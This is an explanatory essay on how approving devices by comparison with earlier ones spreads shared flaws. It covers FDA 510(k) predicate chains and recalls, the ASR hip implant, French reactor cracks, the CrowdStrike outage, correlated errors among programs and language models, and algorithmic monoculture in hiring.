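The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) sets out what the company has to show. The new pump must have the same intended use and technological characteristics as the predicate. If some characteristics differ, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new pump must be as safe and effective as the predicate. Here the company would probably test the battery.

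The company applies at least 90 days before it plans to start selling. If the FDA agrees that the two pumps are "substantially equivalent", it clears the new one. A competitor can then name the new pump as the predicate for its own.

Approving a device by comparison with an earlier one is close to case-based reasoning and has the same weakness, since a fault in an unchanged part may get little attention. Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles (2024) point out in *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* that devices on the market before May 28, 1976 can serve as predicates, and so start a chain of comparisons, although their makers did not have to test them in patients.

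They also report that the FDA cleared more than 3,000 devices this way in 2022, compared with fewer than 200 through three other routes combined. They quote a 1996 Supreme Court opinion that described the process as "focused on equivalence, not safety".

A recalled device can usually still serve as a predicate. The law excludes a device that the FDA has removed from the market, or that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded. But makers typically recall devices voluntarily, so a company can base a new pump on one that its maker recalled for a dangerous fault.

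### Serious recalls among related devices

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined how often new devices are authorized by comparison with recalled ones. They started with all 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I recalls are the most serious kind, for faults with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. They then looked up each device's predicates and its descendants, the later devices that used it as a predicate.

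| Devices with a Class I recall in 2017–2021 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had an earlier Class I recall of their own | 44 of 156 | 28.2% |
| Had a predicate with a Class I recall | 56 of the 127 with known predicates | 44.1% |
| Had a descendant with a Class I recall | 50 of the 104 with descendants | 48.1% |

These shares do not measure the risk of using a recalled predicate. Of the devices that had a serious recall, 44.1% had a recalled predicate, but the share of devices with a recalled predicate that go on to have a serious recall could be far lower. Similarly, the last row counts a device if at least one of its descendants was recalled, and the 104 devices had 265 descendants between them.

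To estimate the risk, the researchers compared devices based on predicates that had a Class I recall with devices based on a matched group of other predicates. Devices in the first group were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.59 to 11.40, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Differences in risk between types of device could produce a large ratio even if no flaw passed from one device to another. For example, a tenth of 1,000 infusion pumps might have serious recalls regardless of their predicates, while none of 9,000 bandages do. Each device's predicate is the same type of device.

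| | Devices | Serious recalls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps with a recalled predicate | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Pumps with another predicate | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Bandages | 9,000 | 0 | 0% |

Pumps with a recalled predicate have the same rate of serious recalls as pumps without one. Across all devices, those with a recalled predicate seem to be 11 times as risky as those without, of which 90 of 9,900 (about 0.9%) have serious recalls.

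Matching is meant to prevent this, but it removes only the differences that researchers match on. Complicated pumps may fail more often than simple ones, and their makers will tend to pick complicated pumps as predicates. A company may also base a new device on its own earlier one, and if its manufacturing is careless, both may be recalled for unrelated reasons. Regulators and hospitals may watch a product family more closely after the first serious recall.

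Also, some recalls come from faults that a copy could not inherit. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* covers devices approved through a stricter route, premarket approval, which usually requires clinical evidence. The FDA attributed 23 of the 43 Class I recalls in that study to the design of the device. Some of the others came from manufacturing faults, which a competitor would not inherit by copying the design.

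Researchers could learn more by comparing why a predicate and its descendant were each recalled. If the batteries in both overheated, the shared design is a likely reason. If the descendant was recalled for a misprinted label, the design is probably irrelevant.

A second study published in 2023 also found this association, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to have a recall. That is much less than 6.4 times, but the study used a different comparison and included less serious recalls. It also found fewer recalls among devices with older predicates, perhaps because faults in a device used for decades have had time to show up.

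### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

A hip replacement has a ball on a stem fixed in the thighbone, and a cup in the pelvis. In a metal-on-metal hip, the ball and the inside of the cup are both metal, and particles that wear off can damage the surrounding tissue. The patient may then need a second operation, called a revision, to replace the implant.

In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the predicates of DePuy's ASR hip system, which the company had recalled in 2010. They then traced the predicates of those predicates, and so on, and found 95 different devices. The makers of the ASR and its ancestors could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices as well as to whole devices.

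Small differences can add up along such a chain. Suppose 5% of patients with the first hip need a revision within ten years, and each new model raises that rate by a tenth. Few tests could distinguish 5% from 5.5%, so each model looks equivalent to the one before it. After eight new models, the rate is 5% × 1.1⁸, or about 10.7%. A comparison with the first hip would reveal the increase, but the rules require only a comparison with a chosen predicate. Real models can improve on their predecessors, so a long chain doesn't necessarily lead to a worse device.

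Combining earlier devices adds a separate risk. The FDA allows a company to name several predicates and combine their features in one device if the predicates share an intended use. A ball from one hip implant and a cup from another may both have good records, but how fast they wear depends on how well they fit together, which neither record covers.

The ASR version for full hip replacement was such a combination. Its cup came from a system for hip resurfacing, in which the surgeon caps the top of the thighbone instead of removing it. DePuy paired this cup with a large metal ball on a conventional stem and sold the combination in the United States without first testing it in a clinical trial. According to the medical blog GeriPal, surgeons put the device into thousands of patients with little proof that it was safe, even though the standard hip had a good track record.

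Ardaugh and colleagues also write, in a passage reproduced on a blog about shoulder surgery, that regulators had never assessed the safety and effectiveness of many older devices used in these comparisons, and that surgeons had stopped using some of them because of poor results. A design that surgeons have abandoned can therefore still help to justify approving later devices based on it. According to The Gray Sheet, a trade publication, the researchers argue that flaws in the process kept the FDA from noticing how often metal-on-metal hip implants needed revision surgery.

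In May 2011 the FDA ordered the makers of all metal-on-metal hips to conduct patient studies of products they were already selling, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

The researchers traced this hip because it had failed, so its history can't show how often long chains of comparisons lead to failures. A successful hip might have just as many earlier devices in its chain. The FDA's order also covered other companies' metal-on-metal hips, which suggests that part of the problem was the material, not this hip's chain of comparisons. The case does show that a long series of approved comparisons can lead to a combination that nobody has tried in patients.

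As with hip implants, the evidence near the start of a chain of surgical meshes can be thin. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two predate the 1976 law, so the FDA's website has no information on their safety. The public summaries of six others were missing. The summaries of the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without details and gave no clinical data. Unpublished data may exist, but a company that picks one of these meshes as a predicate can't read that data.

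### Speed, cost and how many devices fail

Defenders of the route argue that most new devices change little, and that a full clinical trial for every new battery would delay useful improvements and raise their cost. The FDA also has limited staff for thousands of applications a year. It has agreed to cut the average total time to a decision from 128 days in 2023 to 112 in 2027, according to MedTech Dive.

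Most of these devices never have a serious recall. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) followed 3,194 devices that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2023. Makers recalled 6.2% of them, and 11 (0.3%) had a Class I recall, the most serious kind. Plastic surgery devices may be safer than average, since Zhalechian and colleagues found a recall rate of 10.3%, including minor recalls, among more than 31,000 applications in all specialties.

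Nearly all devices come through the 510(k) route, so the large share of recalled devices that used it, which critics often cite, is weak evidence about its safety. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) puts that share at 97%. In the same data, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the rate of recalls and 7.3 times the rate of high-risk recalls of 510(k) devices. Premarket approval is the stricter route, but it handles more dangerous devices, such as those that keep patients alive, so its higher rates don't mean it works less well. The gap shows how strongly the type of device affects recalls, which is also the main reason for caution about the 6.4 figure.

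In remarks published by her university, UCSF, in 2013, Redberg, the senior author of the hip paper, said these implants should go through both premarket approval and randomized trials. Trials would probably have helped with the hip, but they don't reveal every problem. In a study by Mooghali and colleagues of 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval, most features of the devices and of the studies behind them did not predict recalls, according to RAPS, an organization for regulatory professionals. In the study of modified devices, each additional modification per year after approval was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall, although devices with known problems may also need more modifications.

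Recall rates can miss safety problems, because someone has to notice a pattern of failures and connect it to the device before it is recalled. People will notice a pump that stops mid-infusion, but they may never notice an implant that works slightly less well than its predecessor. A device that does no good may never be recalled either.

Speed also affects which precedents companies choose. *How medical device startups describe their products may affect clearance times* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of 239 American startups. First products tended to get clearance sooner when companies compared them with a focused set of established devices, and second products when companies compared them with their own earlier device. Simpler products may be easier both to compare and to clear, so the choice of predicates might not be the cause. If it is, companies have a good reason to stay close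 to a few known designs, and to build on their own work even if it contains a fault they haven't noticed.

### The FDA's advice on choosing predicates

The FDA's 2023 document proposes that a company first list the valid predicates and then narrow the list using four criteria. It should prefer a predicate that

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods,
- has continued to perform safely in use,
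- has no unresolved safety problems related to its design or use, and
- has had no design-related recall.

In effect, the company would retrieve cases by similarity and then select among them by outcome.

In one of the document's examples, a company's search finds many reports that battery failures in an infusion pump seriously injured its operators. The company should then choose another predicate if possible, or otherwise explain how its own pump avoids the problem. But the company has to look for such reports itself. Cleared devices are in one database, recalls are in another that goes back only to November 2002, and reports of injuries and malfunctions are in three others.

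In 2018 the FDA considered publishing the names of devices cleared on the basis of predicates more than ten years old, to encourage companies to use newer ones. It changed its approach after public comments. Age alone is a poor way to judge a predicate, because an old implant may have decades of safety data, while old software may lack protection against present-day hackers.

The advice is still a draft. The FDA's web page marks it as not for implementation, and even a final version would not bind companies. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* places it on the "Under Construction" list, which covers documents the FDA intends to develop as resources permit but has not given priority. In October 2026 the agency published its priorities for the next fiscal year, which include guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical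 robots next year*).

Device makers have asked the FDA to drop the draft. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Commentors ask FDA to withdraw 510(k) and thermal effects guidances*, reports that the manufacturer Abbott and the industry group AdvaMed consider its recommendations inconsistent with the law and argue that the draft would make decisions less predictable and discourage innovation. The legal complaint has some basis, since the statute permits most recalled predicates and the draft discourages them. Joseph Ross, a Yale professor quoted by Medical Xpress (2023), says that closing this loophole would take an act of Congress.

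### Searching for predicates with AI

Similarity search suits this task because the law requires a comparison with a similar device. *Using Large Pre-Trained Language Model to Assist FDA in Premarket Medical Device* (2022) describes a research model that uses embeddings to list the 10 to 15 device types most similar to a short description that an applicant types in. The paper suggests that the FDA could also use the model to spot applications filed under a completely irrelevant type. But because the model lists only device types, it can't show an applicant that a particular predicate has had a recall.

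It is unclear how many companies or FDA reviewers now use AI to find predicates, or how many of their tools flag recalls. There is also no good evidence on whether such tools change which predicates companies choose or how often the resulting devices fail, and the 6.4 figure can't replace that evidence. An AI search might raise the risk by repeatedly suggesting popular devices with hidden faults, or lower it by finding safer alternatives that a hurried employee would miss.

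An ordinary similarity search doesn't use outcomes, so a tool would need recall data to rank a recalled pump lower. Adding these data should be fairly easy because the FDA publishes them. Tracing a predicate's own predicates is harder, since the links are recorded mostly in prose. Zhalechian and colleagues found no structured data linking devices to their predicates, so they wrote a program to extract the names from the summary documents. A missing summary leaves a gap in the chain of predicates.

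With these links, they trained a model to predict recalls from what the FDA knows when an application arrives. Given one device that its maker later recalled and one without a recall, the model assigns the recalled device a higher risk about 78% of the time. The number of recalls among a device's predicates, especially recent ones, was one of the strongest signals. This association is useful for prediction whether the device inherited a flaw from its predicates or belongs to a risky type.

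The researchers then proposed that the model recommend clearing low-risk devices and rejecting high-risk ones, and leave the rest to human experts. In a test on past applications, this would have lowered the recall rate by 32.9%, from 10.3% to about 6.9%, and reduced the experts' workload by 40.5%. But some of the rejected devices would presumably have helped patients without ever needing a recall. Companies would also adapt. If a recalled predicate hurt their chances, they might name a more distantly related device that had never been recalled and leave their design unchanged. The model's risk estimate would then be lower, even though the device had the same fault.

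## What happens when many designs share one flaw

A hospital might buy infusion pumps from two makers so that a fault in one brand does not leave it without pumps. If both designs are based on the same predicate device, they may have the same fault. Testing each pump separately would not measure this risk, because it depends on how often both fail together. The risk can grow even as the designs improve on average.

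### Better estimates with a worse average

Suppose 100 council officers each estimate how many customers a different café terrace can safely hold. One way to judge these estimates is by their mean squared error, the measure that Bavli and Mozer used for jury awards. It has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The bias is the average error of the estimates. The variance measures how much the errors differ from one another and equals the square of their standard deviation.

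Without past cases, the officers' estimates have a bias of 0 and a spread of 10 customers, so their error is 100. Then their software shows all of them the same misleading precedent, a terrace whose approved limit was too high. Their estimates are now 4 customers too high on average, but the spread falls to 6. The error drops to 16 + 36 = 52, so the estimate for each café is more accurate on average.

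Suppose the town uses the average of all the estimates to plan its late buses. Averaging 100 independent errors divides the variance by 100 but leaves the bias unchanged.

| | No precedent | Same misleading precedent for all | Different misleading precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of one estimate | 100 | 16 + 36 = 52 | 16 + 36 = 52 |
| Squared error of the average of 100 | 100 / 100 = 1 | 16 + 36 / 100 = 16.36 | 52 / 100 = 0.52 |

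With the shared precedent, the average is typically off by about 4 customers instead of 1, and the planner's total for the town by about 400 instead of 100. It makes the average worse whenever there are more than four estimates. A café owner and the bus planner could therefore reasonably disagree about the software.

In the last column, each officer sees a different precedent, which pushes their estimate up or down by 4 at random. Each officer is misled as badly as before, but the errors now cancel. The error in the average therefore comes from officers sharing the same misleading precedent. If every court's search returned the harsh list from the Chinese sentencing experiment, the extra months would not average out across the country.

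### One expected failure, with different risks

Sharing a design also changes how failures cluster. Suppose 100 cafés each have an awning with a 1% chance of collapsing this winter. The expected number of collapses is one, whether or not the awnings share a design.

| How the awnings fail | Expected collapses | Chance of none | Chance of five or more | Chance of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, each with a 1% chance | 1 | 37% | 0.3% | Practically zero |
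| 10% chance of a shared flaw, which gives each awning a 10% chance of collapse | 1 | 90% | 9.8% | Practically zero |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw that makes every awning collapse | 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

If each collapse costs the same, the expected cost is the same in all three rows. Sharing a design even makes a winter without any collapse more likely. But if the town's only awning firm can handle four repairs a month, five collapses at once would leave one awning waiting until the next month. Sharing a design matters most when people need some copies to keep working after others fail.

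### Cracks in French reactors

In late 2021, the French utility EDF found cracks in pipes at its Civaux 1 nuclear reactor. The pipes belong to the safety injection system, which supplies cooling water in an emergency. The cause was stress corrosion, in which mechanical stress and chemical conditions together crack metal. The nuclear safety regulator, ASN, reports that nobody had expected such cracks on these pipes, because engineers considered their stainless steel resistant. According to an ASN official's presentation, *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors* (Simon, 2024), the inspectors had been looking for a different kind of damage.

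EDF then found similar defects at the three other reactors of the same standard design, N4, and at Penly 1, which has the P'4 design. It shut down all four N4 reactors and brought forward inspections at several others. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* lists the four N4 reactors and twelve P'4 reactors, the newest 16 in the fleet, as having the most susceptible pipes.

The layout of the pipes was a main reason. In some long horizontal stretches, hot water lies on top of cooler water. The top of the pipe then expands more than the bottom, which puts extra stress on the welds. Simon reports that pipes with this problem, known as thermal stratification, had the most cracks. Since the layout is part of the standard design, EDF had built the same weakness into one reactor after another.

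But layout was not the only cause. In early 2023, EDF found a crack 23 mm deep in a 27 mm thick pipe wall at Penly 1. EDF had considered that pipe safe, partly because of its layout, according to an ASN notice reproduced in Laka's *Stress corrosion*. Builders had repaired the cracked weld during construction. All the cracks at least 6 mm deep were in repaired welds, though many other repaired welds had no cracks. Water temperatures in the pipes also vary between plants of the same design.

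The reactors therefore resemble the middle row of the awning table. A shared design made cracks more likely, but not everything built to it cracked. EDF found 54 cracks more than 2 mm deep in 972 weld inspections across the fleet.

EDF's nuclear plants produced 279 terawatt-hours in 2022, 81.7 terawatt-hours (23%) less than in 2021. S&P Global (2023) attributes the shortfall largely to stress corrosion outages at a dozen reactors. Ordinary maintenance also kept reactors closed, as the grid operator RTE (2023) notes, so the cracks did not cause the whole drop. On average, 54% of the fleet's capacity was available in 2022, compared with 73% from 2015 to 2019.

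The country lost this output because reactors were shut down for inspections and repairs, not because pipes had burst. Once one reactor had cracks, EDF had to shut down the others of the same design to check them. A shared design can therefore cause simultaneous outages even if most of the copies turn out to be sound. ASN had warned in 2013 that the electricity system needed enough spare capacity to cope with a fault affecting several reactors at once.

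### One discovery and one repair for the whole fleet

The standard designs also made the problem easier to find and fix. After the discovery at Civaux 1, EDF knew where to look in the other reactors. In 2022 it developed an ultrasound method for measuring crack depth that it could use throughout the fleet. It also decided to replace all the pipes in the affected systems of every P'4 reactor by the end of 2023, without waiting to find a crack in each. According to EDF, this made the work easier to schedule. No fleet of 16 unrelated designs exists for comparison, but the claim is plausible because engineers can plan a job once and repeat it.

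Standardization also raises the chance that someone notices a fault. Suppose a routine inspection has a 10% chance of finding a hidden crack. If 16 identical reactors all have the crack, the chance that at least one inspection finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, and the operator can then look for it in the rest. If 16 different designs each have a different hidden fault, each inspection has only a 10% chance of finding the fault in its reactor, and a discovery at one reactor does not help the others.

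This benefit depends on knowing where the copies are. EDF has a complete list of its reactors, but no such list links medical devices to the later devices based on them. The operator also has to act on what it finds.

In response to the cracks, a group of European regulators recommended that new reactors have pipes with fewer welds and less thermal stratification, and that operators record every weld repair. ASN is monitoring how EDF applies this advice to its six planned reactors. Without the investigation, the old drawings, which contain the weakness, would have been a natural starting point for new designs.

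### Shared designs and shared live components

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The computers belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and many other organizations, and did very different jobs. But they shared a live component, a piece of software that received its updates from one source.

Copies of a design have no such connection. If 100 café terraces have the same steep ramp, people will trip on different days, and the first accident can serve as a warning to the other cafés. EDF also had time to inspect its other French reactors after it found cracks in some of them. The CrowdStrike update spread too quickly for warnings from the first crashes to protect most of the other computers.

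Repairs also differ, because the owner of a live component can normally correct it once for everyone, while each copy of a design needs its own correction. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in less than an hour and a half, but many of the crashed computers could not receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Sending an update to a few computers first would limit this kind of failure, but nothing similar would fix finished ramps.

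An AI retrieval system can cause both kinds of failure. The search tool is a live component shared by a hundred officers, so if a new embedding model starts ranking one bad case first, all of them may see it the next morning. The council can restore the old model the same day, but that will not change any terraces the officers approved in the meantime, because those are copies of a design.

### Separate authors, same mistakes

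One precaution is to have several people do the same work independently. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs first had to pass 200 random tests, and then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

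Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). At least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. For example, the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. The students were not allowed to discuss the project, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. But they could use any reference books, so some may have relied on the same source.

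Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also catch unusual mistakes more readily than common ones. They studied only one problem and stress that voting may still be useful, but their result means that engineers cannot calculate the reliability of voting as if the failures were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first tests. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

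Many of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program should find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger when the points lie almost in a line. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages. Programs can therefore look very different and still fail in the same cases, so convergence in the wording of code is a poor measure of this risk.

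Despite the shared mistakes, voting groups of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs. One very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that one program. None of the 11 programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so choosing a good author would have worked better here than combining programs from different authors.

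### How often language models are wrong together

Using models from several companies may also protect people less than they expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies.

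Models that answer wrongly can be expected to agree more often than random choice would predict, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Whatever makes that option tempting, shared errors can mislead a majority vote. In a test on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which model was right.

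Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the loss in newer models that judged which of two answers was better. They estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were therefore worth only 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. The correlation among the leading models stayed almost the same when the team adjusted for how hard weaker models found each question.

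A mixed panel of six leading models and five weaker open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on this test, slightly less often than the panel of three (93.3%). On a second test, about safety, the mixed panel was right more often (71.3% against 68.0%). Variety helps only if it adds enough independence to make up for the weaker members' lower accuracy.

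Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that all of them fail at once, in which case no vote among them can produce the right answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

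The clearest parallel to the café example comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), which tested 15 small and medium-sized models on rough numerical estimates. Averaging the answers of 30 copies of the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been unbiased and independent on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The copies' answers varied independently around a wrong answer, so averaging could not remove the error they shared. When the copies revised their answers using one another's, the answers moved much closer together, but the shared error hardly changed.

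It is less clear whether people pick up the models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Spiro then checked whether human forecasts on the website Metaculus moved toward the models' forecasts after ChatGPT appeared. Spiro detected no movement beyond what better information would explain, but the study would probably have missed a small effect. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to follow the models, because their own forecasts were more accurate.

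None of these studies tested whether an archive makes errors more or less alike.

### A better ranking that leaves both firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied what happens when those sharing a source compete with one another, unlike the people and programs discussed so far. In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

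An invented example shows how both firms can lose. The best of three candidates is worth 100 to a firm, the next 50 and the last 0. A human evaluator and an algorithm each rank the candidates, and both sometimes put them in the wrong order. Each additional pair in the wrong order makes a ranking 0.5 times as likely for the evaluator and 0.46 times as likely for the algorithm. The evaluator therefore ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm 59.8%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

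| | Competitor uses its own evaluator | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm gets a better result with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both firms use it. Each then averages 61.8, instead of the 62.1 it would have averaged if both had used their own evaluators. Separate evaluators do better because the second sometimes notices a good candidate whom the first missed. Both firms miss the best candidate 11.6% of the time with separate evaluators and 12.7% of the time with the shared algorithm, even though the algorithm is the more accurate method.

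Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such an algorithm exists, whatever the accuracy of the human evaluators, if two conditions hold:

- When two equally accurate, independent rankings have different first choices, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than its second choice.
- The firm that chooses second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

These conditions hold in several but not all standard models of ranking errors. In the well-known Plackett-Luce model, it makes no difference whether firms share one ranking or use independent rankings that are equally accurate. In another model, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. The harm also disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators.

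The model also assumes that the human evaluators make independent errors. If both evaluators learned from the same textbook or consult the same past hires, they are already partly a monoculture, so switching to an algorithm reduces variety less.

The loss may be small. It is half a percent in the invented example and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied a related hiring market and proved a limit on how much total value firms can lose. The paper concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that setting, but leaves open whether this holds in other models.

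Individual applicants can still lose a great deal when the total hardly changes. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because careful, independent firms would also have rejected some applicants as unsuitable. A fairer measure would be the number of suitable applicants rejected by every firm.

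An archive of past hires could have the same effect if competing firms used it to rank applicants. The argument does not apply to the council's officers, because when one officer approves a café's terrace, another can still approve a good one.
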